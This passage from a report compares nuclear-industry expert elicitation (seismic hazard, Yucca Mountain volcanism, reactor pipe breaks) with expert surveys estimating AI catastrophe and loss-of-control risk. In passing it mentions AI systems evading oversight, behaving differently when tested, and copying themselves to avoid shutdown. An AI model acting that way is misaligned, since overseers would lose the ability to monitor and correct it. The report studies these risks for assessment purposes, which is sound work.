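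A single expert can account for most of that top tenth. One of the five ground-motion experts in the Livermore study favoured a model that predicted much stronger shaking than the others' models, and leaving that expert out lowered the mean considerably at many sites. Suppose four experts say that a given level of shaking occurs once in 100,000 years and the fifth says once in 1,000 years. The median is 10^-5 a year and the mean is about 2 × 10^-4 a year, with 96% of the mean coming from the fifth expert's estimate.

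These studies replaced a method that was worse in one respect, because engineers designed for the largest earthquake they considered credible without asking how often it would happen. The NRC's 2012 guidance on seismic studies reports that when analysts later calculated how often shaking would exceed the design level, the answers for existing plants differed by a factor of nearly a hundred. The two studies published conflicting numbers, which at least made it possible to find out why the numbers differed.

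### The SSHAC process

The NRC, the DOE and EPRI then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend a better method. *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998) summarises the committee's conclusion that hazard studies disagree more often because of how they were run than because of differences over the science. In earlier studies, nobody had clear responsibility for the combined result, experts rarely met face to face, and sponsors fixed the averaging formula before seeing any answers. Experts also played several roles at once without knowing which one they were in.

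The committee separated these roles. A *proponent* argues for a particular model, often their own. An *evaluator* weighs all the models impartially. An *integrator* combines the evaluations into one distribution and takes responsibility for defending it. The same scientist may temporarily act as a proponent to explain a model, but everyone in the room has to know when this happens.

The committee also distinguished four kinds of consensus. Experts might agree on one value, on one probability distribution, on a distribution that represents the panel, or on a distribution that represents the whole scientific community. SSHAC aims for the last because it is probably the easiest to reach. For example, two seismologists who cannot agree about a fault can still agree that about a third of their colleagues hold one of the competing views.

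This aim changes how the integrator treats an outlier. One past study included an expert who was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the Mercalli scale would strike throughout the northeastern United States. On a panel of five, that expert would have a fifth of the weight. If the panel agrees that only one in a hundred specialists would hold this view, the integrator can reduce the weight to one in a hundred. In the example above, the mean would fall from about 2 × 10^-4 to 2 × 10^-5. Budnitz and colleagues call an expert an outlier only if the expert is far from the others and can't support the position with data or reasoning that the others find solid, so a well-argued minority view keeps its weight.

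Even the reduced weight would be enough to raise an estimate for AI above one in a million. If one informed specialist in a hundred puts the yearly chance of losing control at 1%, and the other 99 put it at zero, the community's mean is 10^-4. A faithful SSHAC study would have to report that figure or show that the specialist's position is technically indefensible.

Studies come in four levels. At Level 1, a small team reviews the existing data and models, and at Level 2 it also consults outside specialists. A Level 3 study includes at least three workshops: one on the data, one where proponents defend rival models, and one where the team presents its draft and hears objections. At Level 4, a panel of evaluators makes separate assessments, and a facilitator-integrator combines them. Higher levels cost more and give regulators more assurance. American reactor owners used Level 3 when they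 reassessed their earthquake hazards after the Fukushima accident.

At every level, the team tries to capture what the NRC's current guidance, *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), calls "the center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is the distribution's upper and lower limits. The team should leave out models it considers indefensible rather than give them a token weight to look inclusive. A separate review panel follows the project from the start and writes a closing letter if it is satisfied.

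According to the guidance, no quantitative test can prove that a team has captured the range, so confidence comes from following the process and from the reviewers' endorsement. SSHAC does not score experts on questions with known answers, as Cooke's method does. Its main intended benefit is that two competent teams will get similar results, unlike the 1980s studies. But two teams drawing on the same community would also share any mistakes common in that community.

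### A volcano under a waste repository

Budnitz and colleagues mention that the process was soon applied to volcanic hazard in Nevada. The site was Yucca Mountain, where the US government planned to bury high-level radioactive waste, and the fear was that magma might rise through the tunnels. For the 1996 study, ten earth scientists each modelled how often volcanic events happen in the region and where the next one might occur. Each model gave a yearly frequency of magma cutting through the repository.

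The combined mean was about 1.5 × 10^-8 a year, with a 90% range from roughly 5 × 10^-10 to 5 × 10^-8. The experts' interpretations differed significantly, but most of the hundredfold range came from each expert's uncertainty about their own model. The region has few volcanoes to count, and it is unclear what determines their location.

The experts reached a frequency this low by multiplying two much larger numbers. If the region has five volcanic events in a million years, and one in 300 would hit the repository, the frequency is about 1.7 × 10^-8 a year. Geologists can estimate the rate of events by dating old lava, because the record goes back millions of years, and the chance of a hit mostly from geometry. An AI panel has only a few years of evidence about systems that keep changing.

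Federal rules allowed the DOE to leave an event out of its safety assessment if the event had less than one chance in 10,000 of happening in 10,000 years, or about 10^-8 a year. The panel's mean was slightly above this threshold and its range extended to both sides, so the DOE kept volcanic activity in the assessment and calculated how much radiation an eruption would release. The elicitation placed the danger near the threshold but did not establish that it was small enough to ignore, and the DOE could then rely on an analysis of the consequences. Relying on such an analysis is harder with loss of control, where the worst consequence is extinction.

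### How often a reactor pipe breaks

The third case is closest to what an AI developer would have to do, because it concerns failures of a designed system. US rules require a reactor's emergency cooling to cope with a sudden, complete break of the largest pipe in its cooling circuit. Engineers widely regard such a break as extremely unlikely, and the NRC wanted to base its strictest requirements on a smaller one. To choose the size, it needed to know how often breaks of each size happen. Reactors had had small loss-of-coolant accidents, in which water escapes faster than the plant's normal supply can replace it, but no larger ones.

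NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process*, published in 2008 and usually called NUREG-1829, describes how twelve experts estimated the frequency of these accidents. NRC staff began with 55 names, approached 25 people and chose twelve, all with at least 25 years of relevant experience. They included specialists in metal fatigue, pipe design, inspection and operating records.

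The staff first tested the method on themselves. In this pilot they estimated changes relative to published accident frequencies, which was hard because nobody knew exactly what conditions the published figures assumed. For the real panel they therefore defined *base cases*, each a pipe with a specified material, load and type of damage. One was a 30-inch pipe that carries hot water out of a pressurised-water reactor. A few panel members calculated break frequencies for these cases, some from operating records and some from models of how cracks grow.

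The other questions were mostly about ratios. An expert would choose a base case and say how much more or less likely a different pipe was to break, giving a middle value and 5% and 95% bounds. If the base-case pipe breaks once in a million years and the expert thinks another pipe is three times as likely to break, the second pipe's frequency is 3 × 10^-6 a year. The analysts then added up the frequencies for all the pipes and other parts. Asking for ratios spares experts from estimating millionths directly, but an error in the base case carries over into every answer anchored to it.

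The experts met as a panel to agree on the questions, then worked on their answers at home. Each then spent a day with a team of interviewers, who recorded the answers and the reasons for them. Afterwards the experts saw the group's results, discussed them and could revise their own answers.

| Boiling-water reactor: break wider than | Median | Mean | Pressurised-water reactor: break wider than | Median | Mean |
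| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 inch | 3.0 × 10^-4 | 6.5 × 10^-4 | 0.5 inch | 3.9 × 10^-3 | 7.3 × 10^-3 |
| 1.9 inches | 5.0 × 10^-5 | 1.3 × 10^-4 | 1.6 inches | 1.4 × 10^-4 | 6.4 × 10^-4 |
| 3.25 inches | 9.7 × 10^-6 | 2.9 × 10^-5 | 3 inches | 3.4 × 10^-6 | 1.6 × 10^-5 |
| 7 inches | 2.2 × 10^-6 | 7.3 × 10^-6 | 7 inches | 3.1 × 10^-7 | 1.6 × 10^-6 |
| 18 inches | 2.9 × 10^-7 | 1.5 × 10^-6 | 14 inches | 1.2 × 10^-8 | 2.0 × 10^-7 |
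| 41 inches | 2.9 × 10^-10 | 6.3 × 10^-9 | 31 inches | 1.2 × 10^-9 | 2.9 × 10^-8 |

The figures are yearly frequencies for an average American reactor after 25 years of operation. Only the top row can be compared with experience. Up to the end of 2006, small loss-of-coolant accidents had happened at a rate of 5.5 × 10^-4 a year in boiling-water reactors and 3.6 × 10^-3 a year in pressurised-water reactors. The panel's mean was close to the observed rate for boiling-water reactors and twice the observed rate for pressurised-water reactors. The experts knew these records, so the agreement is weak evidence of their foresight. For large breaks, even 5,000 reactor-years without one would only show that the frequency is below about 6 × 10^-4 a year, which is hundreds of times higher than the panel's mean for a 7-inch break in a pressurised-water reactor.

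The experts were less certain about larger breaks. In pressurised-water reactors, the 95% bound is 33 times the 5% bound for the smallest break category and about 2,300 times the 5% bound for the largest.

The estimates also leave out pipe breaks caused by earthquakes (which got a separate study), severe water hammer (a violent pressure surge), dropped cranes, counterfeit materials and deliberate rule-breaking. The panel considered ageing under normal operation and assumed that regulators would keep catching badly run plants. Dividing up the work this way is sensible, but it means that 2.9 × 10^-8 is not the frequency of a 31-inch break from all causes. If the excluded causes added one in ten million a year, the total would be more than four times the panel's figure. For AI, the equivalent exclusions would be sabotage, theft of the model and a developer that ignores its own safety rules,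 which may account for most of the risk.

### Overconfidence and the choice of average

During training, the panel members and some of the staff answered four questions about the number and health of older American men, giving ranges that should have contained the truth 90% of the time. The ranges contained it 82% of the time on the first question and between 61% and 72% on the other three. Because of these results, the analysts widened the pipe-break ranges of experts whose ranges were relatively narrow. They decided against correcting every expert's ranges because that could raise the means by amounts they considered unsupportable.

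Brothers, who reviewed the draft for the NRC, doubted that any correction was needed, because people who are overconfident about health statistics may be well calibrated in their own field, and asking for ratios may itself reduce overconfidence. The first reason looks too optimistic. The geotechnical engineers who all misjudged the embankment were working in their own field, and so were the experts in Cooke's studies, about three quarters of whom failed the accuracy test. Brothers also thought the organisers could have encouraged more discussion between panel members. The organisers had preferred to preserve the diversity of opinion, whereas SSHAC has experts argue intensively to find out why their opinions differ.

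The choice of averaging method affected the results more than anything else in the analysis. The figures in the table are geometric means of the experts' individual medians and means. The analysts also tried arithmetic means and a mixture of the experts' full distributions. Both could give significantly higher group means and upper bounds, because the highest answers influence them more.

The choice between median and mean can also decide whether an estimate meets a target of at most one in a million. For pipe breaks wider than 7 inches in a pressurised-water reactor, the panel's median is about 0.3 in a million, which meets the target, but its mean is 1.6 in a million, which does not.

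In November 2007 the staff defended their method before a subcommittee of the NRC's reactor safety advisers, chaired by George Apostolakis, a member of the original SSHAC committee. According to the transcript, NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Reliability and PRA Subcommittee* (2007), study co-author Robert Tregoning said the geometric mean suited the study's aims because it was close to the middle of the group's opinion. Apostolakis called this "a tautology". Lee Abramson, another co-author, added that in past elicitations the middle of the group had usually been closer to the truth than the extremes. Apostolakis answered that an earlier NRC risk study, NUREG-1150, had used arithmetic means, and called the choice "a matter of aesthetics".

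Abramson's evidence is relevant, but it comes from questions whose answers later became known, so it can't show whether the middle of a group's estimates is also close to the truth for probabilities around 10^-8. The geometric mean is a fair summary of what the panel thought. The arithmetic mean seems better for someone who has to limit the expected number of accidents, because it gives more weight to the high estimates.

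The study recommends no single set of figures for every purpose, and the NRC used the results in two ways. *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident Frequencies for the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models* (Eide, Rasmuson and Atwood, 2008) chose the geometric means for the NRC's computer models of plant risk, because those models are meant to contain central estimates and an arithmetic mean would mostly reflect the highest expert's estimate. The staff writing the new cooling rule looked at all the averages and, according to Apostolakis, added a margin beyond the most conservative one. The advisers still objected to the draft rule, and the commission agreed that it needed more defence in depth, meaning extra layers of protection in case one fails.

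### Going back to the pipes in 2025

In February 2025, analysts working for the NRC used two methods to check the old pipe-break frequency estimates against twenty more years of evidence (Sallaberry, Brust and colleagues, 2025, *Reexamination of NUREG-1829 Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequency Estimates*). The estimates had become relevant again because the NRC was considering whether reactors could use more highly enriched fuel.

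The first was a newer computer program that simulates how cracks start, grow and leak in a pipe. They ran it on four pipes from the original base cases. For the 30-inch pipe, no simulated history ended in a loss-of-coolant accident of any size, even when they used the stresses in a weld that had cracked and leaked at the V. C. Summer plant in South Carolina in 2000. They could therefore calculate only an upper limit. For the 10-inch pipe, a few histories ended in a break, the first after about 35 years. All the results were within or below the range that the panel members had calculated for the base cases.

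The simulations checked the physics, but only for the panel's starting points. They did not test the ratios the experts used to extrapolate from four well-studied pipes to the whole reactor, or the average that combined the experts' answers.

The second method used operating experience. It multiplied the yearly rate of precursors, in this case cracks and leaks found in welds, by the probability that a precursor becomes a break. For breaks of 7 inches and more, the new frequencies were at least ten times lower than those from 2008. Sallaberry and colleagues attribute the drop to better water chemistry, treatments that reduce stress in the welds, more inspections and more resistant materials.

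A tenfold fall looks like strong support for the 2008 panel, but the conditional probabilities came from the panel itself. No large pipe had broken, so nobody could count how many cracks lead to a break. The analysts took the panel's break frequency and divided it by the precursor rate of the time. Leaving aside the spread of the distributions, the calculation is

new break frequency = new precursor rate × (2008 break frequency ÷ old precursor rate).

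The new estimate is therefore the old one, adjusted for the change in the number of cracks and leaks. Suppose the old rate of these precursors was one in a thousand a year and the panel put the break frequency at 10^-7, implying that one precursor in 10,000 becomes a break. If precursors become ten times rarer, the new estimate of the break frequency is 10^-8. But if one precursor in 100 actually becomes a break, the correct frequency is 10^-6, and no amount of data on cracks would reveal the mistake.

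Bengt Lydell, who co-wrote the re-examination, also sat on the 2008 panel and calculated some of its base cases. His co-authors work for a company that employed another panel member. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it is another reason not to count the 2025 result as independent confirmation of the very low frequencies.

The new data did test one of the panel's predictions. In the early 2000s, its members worried about a form of cracking in pressurised-water reactors for which the industry had no effective remedy. Most expected the industry to find one in time and break frequencies to stay roughly stable for the next 15 years. A wave of new cracks would have proved them wrong, but none came. They were right about the trend, or even slightly pessimistic, but it remains unknown whether their estimates of the break frequencies themselves were accurate.

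### When the NRC accepts elicitation

The NRC set out its own conditions for using formal elicitation in 1996 in NUREG-1563, a staff position written for the nuclear waste programme. NUREG-1563 says a formal elicitation is worth considering when data are not reasonably obtainable or an analysis is impractical, when large uncertainties matter to whether a site complies with the rules, when more than one model fits the data, or when someone has to judge whether a supposedly cautious assumption is cautious enough. It also describes an acceptable procedure, from defining the objectives and choosing experts to feedback, aggregation and documentation. According to the NRC's 2018 seismic guidance, later documents refine this advice without contradicting it.

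Loss of control easily meets the first three conditions. But the 2012 guidance also says that experts should quantify only the uncertainty that remains after appropriate data collection and analysis. The pipe panel could draw on decades of inspection records and several crack-growth models. AI developers have no shared, long-running count of how often their models evade oversight, so a panel on loss of control would partly be guessing at quantities that someone could measure.

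### What the panels had to work with

The pipe experts were estimating the outcome of a process that engineers understand fairly well. Cracks in steel grow at rates that depend on stress, temperature and water chemistry, and an engineering code lists some of those rates. Pipes degrade mainly through two kinds of fatigue, stress corrosion cracking, and corrosion by fast-flowing water. Each acts on metal in a known place, usually a weld. The panel also allowed for new mechanisms in its forecasts for older reactors.

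Many panel members considered cracks and leaks a good guide to how likely a type of damage is to break a pipe. Inspectors can look for them, and the plant can repair the weld or replace the pipe. Inspecting a weld also doesn't change how it behaves afterwards, whereas an AI system may behave differently when it detects a test.

No accepted equation describes how an AI model's behaviour changes as it becomes more capable, and there is no agreed list of the ways control could fail. Precursors have occurred, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, but the rate at which they develop into loss of control is unknown. The pipe analysts took the corresponding figure from a panel that could anchor its answers to crack models and base cases, whereas an AI panel would have to estimate it without either.

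## What surveys and panels have estimated for AI catastrophe

The pipe panel started from base cases and worked up to a whole reactor. Most large studies of AI catastrophe have instead used bottom-line elicitation, in which organisers ask experts directly for the probability of the final disaster. Since 2022 a few thousand people have answered such questions. With one exception, the typical answers work out at between ten and tens of thousands of times the one-in-a-million target. But the questions covered different events, and none was about how likely a particular developer is to lose control of its systems in a given year.

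### The LEAP panel in 2026

The newest probabilities come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer new questions every few weeks or months. Its ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the organisers asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity (over 800 million people at today's population) within a five-year period.

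The experts gave probabilities under two assumptions about AI in 2030. If progress is slow and AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert put the probability at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the medians were 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute calls this a fivefold difference, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 medians differ more than twelvefold. Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress so far, so the slow-progress figures probably deserve less weight.

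Calculating a single probability requires knowing how likely each scenario is. LEAP's 23% figure for rapid progress can't serve as a weight, because it is the average expert's prediction of the share of panel members who would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario best described the state of AI. Someone certain of slow progress would have given the same answer if they expected 23% of their colleagues to choose the rapid scenario. An earlier LEAP report presented the figure as the probability of rapid progress. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, critics pointed out that the organisers had never asked for that probability, and the institute corrected the wording.

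Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. The median expert gave a 62% chance of a smaller disaster by the end of 2050, defined as an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the general public 35%. Because the superforecasters were more worried than the experts on this question, their low estimates of extinction don't come from a general belief that AI is harmless.

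The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe of the same size from any cause. The median was 15% by 2100 under rapid progress, against 10% for AI alone. Subtracting the medians, which is only a rough guide, leaves about 5% for all other causes, or about one such catastrophe every 1,500 years. That rate is at least plausible, since the last event on this scale may have been the Black Death in the fourteenth century.

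### The MIT Delphi study and its definition of catastrophe

Another study published in June 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), gave much higher estimates. It surveyed 272 experts in three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 types of risk, the experts who considered themselves knowledgeable about it (34 to 163 per risk) divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

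On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody adds new AI safeguards. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. If governments and companies make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, five risks stay above 10% and all 24 stay above 5%. AI pursuing its own goals against human goals or values, the type of risk closest to loss of control, got about 17% without new safeguards and 9% with them.

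These percentages depend on an unusually broad definition of catastrophe. MIT FutureTech, the research group that hosts the data, lists ten kinds of harm, any one of which is enough. They include more than a million deaths, a financial loss above $100 billion, a collapse of infrastructure that leaves several countries without power, and a global loss of privacy. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts had to use the most severe level. A $100 billion loss with no deaths therefore gets the same rating as human extinction. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after pilot testing an earlier draft, partly because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year.

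LEAP's answers about smaller disasters suggest that the definition of catastrophe matters a lot. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 and, if one happens, a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. Together these imply about a 15% chance by 2031, within the range of the Delphi answers. LEAP's experts gave 0.08% or 1% for the deaths of a tenth of humanity by 2030, so the Delphi panel may have been thinking mostly of very expensive accidents. Saeri and colleagues also point to the definition when they compare their results with earlier forecasts of 0.01% to 0.35% for some 800 million deaths by 2030.

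News coverage left out this distinction. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) gave a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do mass harm "that could kill millions". It omitted the financial alternative, so a reader would reasonably conclude that experts see a 20% chance of millions of deaths.

The answer format may also have raised the estimates. People who have to divide points among several boxes tend towards an even split, which here would put 20 points on catastrophe. This can't be the whole explanation, because an even split would give an average severity of 3 on the five-point scale, and the worst risks scored about 3.5. But this tendency makes the format poorly suited to measuring very small probabilities. An expert who thought a risk had a one-in-a-million chance of becoming catastrophic would have had to give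 the catastrophe box 0.0001 of a point.

Adding up the probabilities of the 24 risks would not give a reliable estimate of the chance that at least one catastrophe happens. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for that chance, and they expect the risks to be correlated.

### Earlier studies

In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Its main question, quoted by Kestin and Soares, was about the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 people who received this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. For a version limited to the next 100 years, the median was also 5% and the mean was 14.4%, the figure that *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites.

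A third version of the question covered extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. Its median answer was 10%, twice the median for the main question. Yet this outcome can't be more probable, because every case of it also fits the main question. Different researchers answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Perhaps naming a mechanism raised the answers by making the outcome easier to imagine.

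According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich declined to take part after reading the questions because many of them took the perspective of people already worried about existential risk. Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited. If other sceptics declined for the same reason, some of the lowest answers are missing from the results.

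In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.1% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100. The median concerned participant gave 25%. The gap shows how far informed people can differ, but not how common either view is, because the institute chose participants by their opinions.

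The institute had noticed this gap a year earlier, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Hadshar reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part between June and October 2022. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. For extinction caused by AI by 2100, the median estimate was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. For an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of people, the medians were about 2% and 12%. Four years later, LEAP's experts gave 2% or 10% for a catastrophe of that size, depending on the assumed speed of AI progress. The two panels had different members and the LEAP figures are conditional, but there is no obvious sign that four years of fast AI progress raised expert estimates.

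### The answers as annual rates

To compare these figures with the target, one can reverse the earlier calculation for a constant annual risk. If *P* is the probability of at least one catastrophe in *T* years, the annual rate is

−ln(1 − *P*) / *T*.

For small probabilities, this is almost the same as *P* divided by *T*. In the table, *T* runs from the time of each study to the end of the deadline year, so it is 78 years for the tournament's 2100 questions. All estimates are medians except those from the Delphi study, which are means.

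| Study and group | Event and deadline | Estimate | Rate per year | Multiple of the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-in-a-million target | Loss of control | – | 10^-6 | 1 |
| LEAP 2026, experts, slow progress | Over 10% of people die, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1.8 × 10^-4 | 180 |
| LEAP 2026, experts, slow progress | Same, by 2050 | 1% | 4.1 × 10^-4 | 410 |
| LEAP 2026, experts, slow progress | Same, by 2100 | 2% | 2.7 × 10^-4 | 270 |
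| LEAP 2026, experts, rapid progress | Same, by 2030 | 1% | 2.2 × 10^-3 | 2,200 |
| LEAP 2026, experts, rapid progress | Same, by 2050 | 5% | 2.1 × 10^-3 | 2,100 |
| LEAP 2026, experts, rapid progress | Same, by 2100 | 10% | 1.4 × 10^-3 | 1,400 |
| Delphi 2025, AI pursuing its own goals, with safeguards | Over a million deaths, $100 billion lost or equivalent, within five years | 9% | 1.9 × 10^-2 | 19,000 |
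| Delphi 2025, dangerous capabilities, no new safeguards | Same | 21.5% | 4.8 × 10^-2 | 48,000 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, within 100 years | 5% | 5.1 × 10^-4 | 510 |
| Adversarial collaboration 2023, sceptics | Existential catastrophe, by 2100 | 0.1% | 1.3 × 10^-5 | 13 |
| Adversarial collaboration 2023, concerned | Same | 25% | 3.7 × 10^-3 | 3,700 |
| Tournament 2022, superforecasters | Extinction, by 2100 | 0.38% | 4.9 × 10^-5 | 49 |
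| Tournament 2022, AI experts | Same | 3% | 3.9 × 10^-4 | 390 |
| Tournament 2022, superforecasters | Extinction, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 1.2 × 10^-7 | 0.12 |

The forecasters don't quite share the assumption of a constant rate. Under rapid progress, the LEAP medians imply a risk of about 2.2 in a thousand a year until 2030, 2.1 from then until 2050, and 1.1 for the rest of the century. These experts apparently think the danger is greatest in the first decades after AI overtakes people. For LEAP, the error from assuming a constant rate is small, since the rate stays within a factor of about two.

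The error is very large for the superforecasters in the tournament, and it explains the only estimate in the table that meets the target. Their median for extinction by 2030 was one in a million over eight years. Their median for 2050 was 0.03%, and their answers imply about 70 in a million a year in the second half of the century, nearly 600 times the rate before 2030. Presumably they thought AI would stay too weak to kill everyone in the 2020s, but their short-range forecasts underestimated AI progress. So the one group median below one in a million a year probably relied on a forecast of slow progress that has already proved wrong. It's also possible that some of them typed 0.0001% to mean "practically impossible" rather than as a precise estimate.

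### Answers at or near zero

A median doesn't show how far individual answers are from it. If half of a group answers 5% or more, the median is at least 5% whether the rest say 4% or one in a billion. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, a quarter of researchers gave a 0% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction, while 48% gave at least 10%. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10% to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports individual answers ranging from effectively zero to near certainty. The highest estimate in its list of named people is 99.9%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, though many of the listed estimates have no time limit.

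LEAP's published summary of the ninth wave gives medians without the spread. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts across all of the panel's earlier questions came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. In the Delphi study, the experts differed most over how many points to put on catastrophe, particularly for misalignment, dangerous capabilities and other risks without a historical record.

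The quarter of researchers who answered 0% do not necessarily support a very low estimate, because someone who answers in whole percentages writes 0% for anything below half a per cent. Half a per cent over a century is about 50 in a million a year, so a researcher could honestly answer 0% and still think the risk was almost fifty times the target. The zero answers matter most for the target, but they are also the least precise, since nobody asked whether they meant one in a thousand, one in a billion or impossible.

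The effect of zero estimates on a pooled result depends on the pooling rule. With a median of 5%, the linear pool can't fall below 2.5%, even if everyone under the median wrote zero. A probability of 2.5% over a century is about 250 times the target. The geometric pool would fall to zero unless the organisers replaced the zeros with a small number, and whether the panel met the target could depend on the number they chose.

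### What months of discussion did and did not change

The tournament's organisers hoped that experts and superforecasters would persuade each other. Participants first forecast alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. They had four months and could earn money for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. Even so, the superforecasters and the AI experts hardly converged on the risk of extinction from AI.

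The adversarial collaboration was an attempt to find out why. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, discussed the subject with the other side and talked to outside experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that neither group moved much towards the other. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the arguments in the project. The concerned group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end.

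Participants on both sides put in many hours and seemed to understand the opposing arguments. The organisers took this as evidence against the possibility that the disagreement came from misunderstanding or lack of effort.

Another possible explanation for the disagreement was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, it would soon become clear who was right. The participants therefore looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that learning the answer to a question like this should narrow the gap of twenty percentage points by only about one point. This suggests that a few more years of evidence may not settle the matter, but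 the calculation relies on people's guesses about how they would react, and they might react more strongly than they predicted if they saw an AI system escape.

Most of the disagreement concerned the longer term. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI will outperform people in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. The sceptics thought that AI would take longer to transform the world, that developers would find it fairly easy to make AI do what people want, or that people would notice trouble and stop it in time. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a large fall in population or very low well-being, the median estimates were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. The sceptics' 0.1% is therefore partly a claim about timing and doesn't imply that they considered AI systems safe by design.

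The groups also started from different priors. The sceptics began with how rarely the world changes drastically and wanted strong evidence before expecting such a change. The concerned participants expected drastic change from the arrival of something more intelligent than humans, and wanted strong evidence that it would go well. As with the two experts who started at one in a million and one in a hundred, a few uneventful years would do little to bring the groups' views together.

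Through discussion, participants located their disagreement, ruled out simple misunderstanding and agreed on which near-term events were worth watching. For a regulator, that may be more useful than a compromise figure that neither side believes. But a longer or better-run meeting is unlikely to turn the present range of opinion into a consensus at one in a million. At the Harvard talk, many newcomers raised their estimates after a single evening, so people seem most likely to change their minds before they have thought much about the subject.

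### From catastrophe to loss of control

Several 2026 surveys asked what people would tolerate or want done instead of asking for numerical estimates of the risk. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of American national security leaders, 61% thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe was at or above the level at which they would question continuing to pursue US leadership in AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. By September 2026, millions of people were discovering that leading researchers talk about odds of 10%, 20% or more, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). These reports suggest that many well-informed people find the risk too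 high by their own standards, but they might tolerate a risk far higher than one in a million.

The probabilities in the table relate only indirectly to the target. They cover deaths or lasting disempowerment by any cause, so they include cases where terrorists use AI to make a virus. They exclude cases where people lose control of an AI system but deaths fall below the threshold. They also cover the whole world, including careless developers and stolen models, while a developer's safety claim covers only its own systems.

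Still, anyone who accepts one of these estimates can put the chance of losing control only so low. Let *C* be the annual chance of an AI catastrophe anywhere and *s* the share of that chance that comes through loss of control. Those catastrophes can't happen unless somebody loses control first, so the annual chance of loss of control is at least *s* × *C*. In the LEAP estimate for slow progress to 2100, *C* is 2.7 × 10^-4. Someone who accepts this figure can put the world's chance of losing control at one in a million a year only if loss of control accounts for less than one in 270 of the catastrophes. If the one-in-a-million target applies separately to five equally risky developers, the limit is about one in 54. Under rapid progress it is about one in 280.

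Hardly anyone who worries about AI thinks loss of control accounts for so small a share of the risk. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration put the risk at 1.3 × 10^-5, which allows a larger share. At that figure, five developers could each meet the target as long as loss of control accounted for less than about two fifths of the risk and almost always ended in existential catastrophe. If only one loss of control in ten ended that way, the share would have to be below 4%.

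A developer could reply that it is much more careful than the average company these forecasters had in mind, and that may be true. But on the LEAP figures, it would have to be at least five times safer than average under slow progress and nearly thirty times safer under rapid progress, even if loss of control accounted for only a tenth of the risk and five developers shared that tenth equally. The surveys can't show whether it is that much safer, because nobody asked the respondents about any particular company's systems.

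## Who the experts are, and what interests and information they share

None of the people in these surveys has seen an AI catastrophe. The experts on the pipe panel had not seen a large reactor pipe burst either, but they had spent their careers studying the steps that could lead to a burst. Expertise about loss of control of AI would also have to be knowledge of the steps that could lead to it. Those steps range from how developers train a model to how a government reacts when something goes wrong, and no profession covers them all.

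### What each profession could contribute

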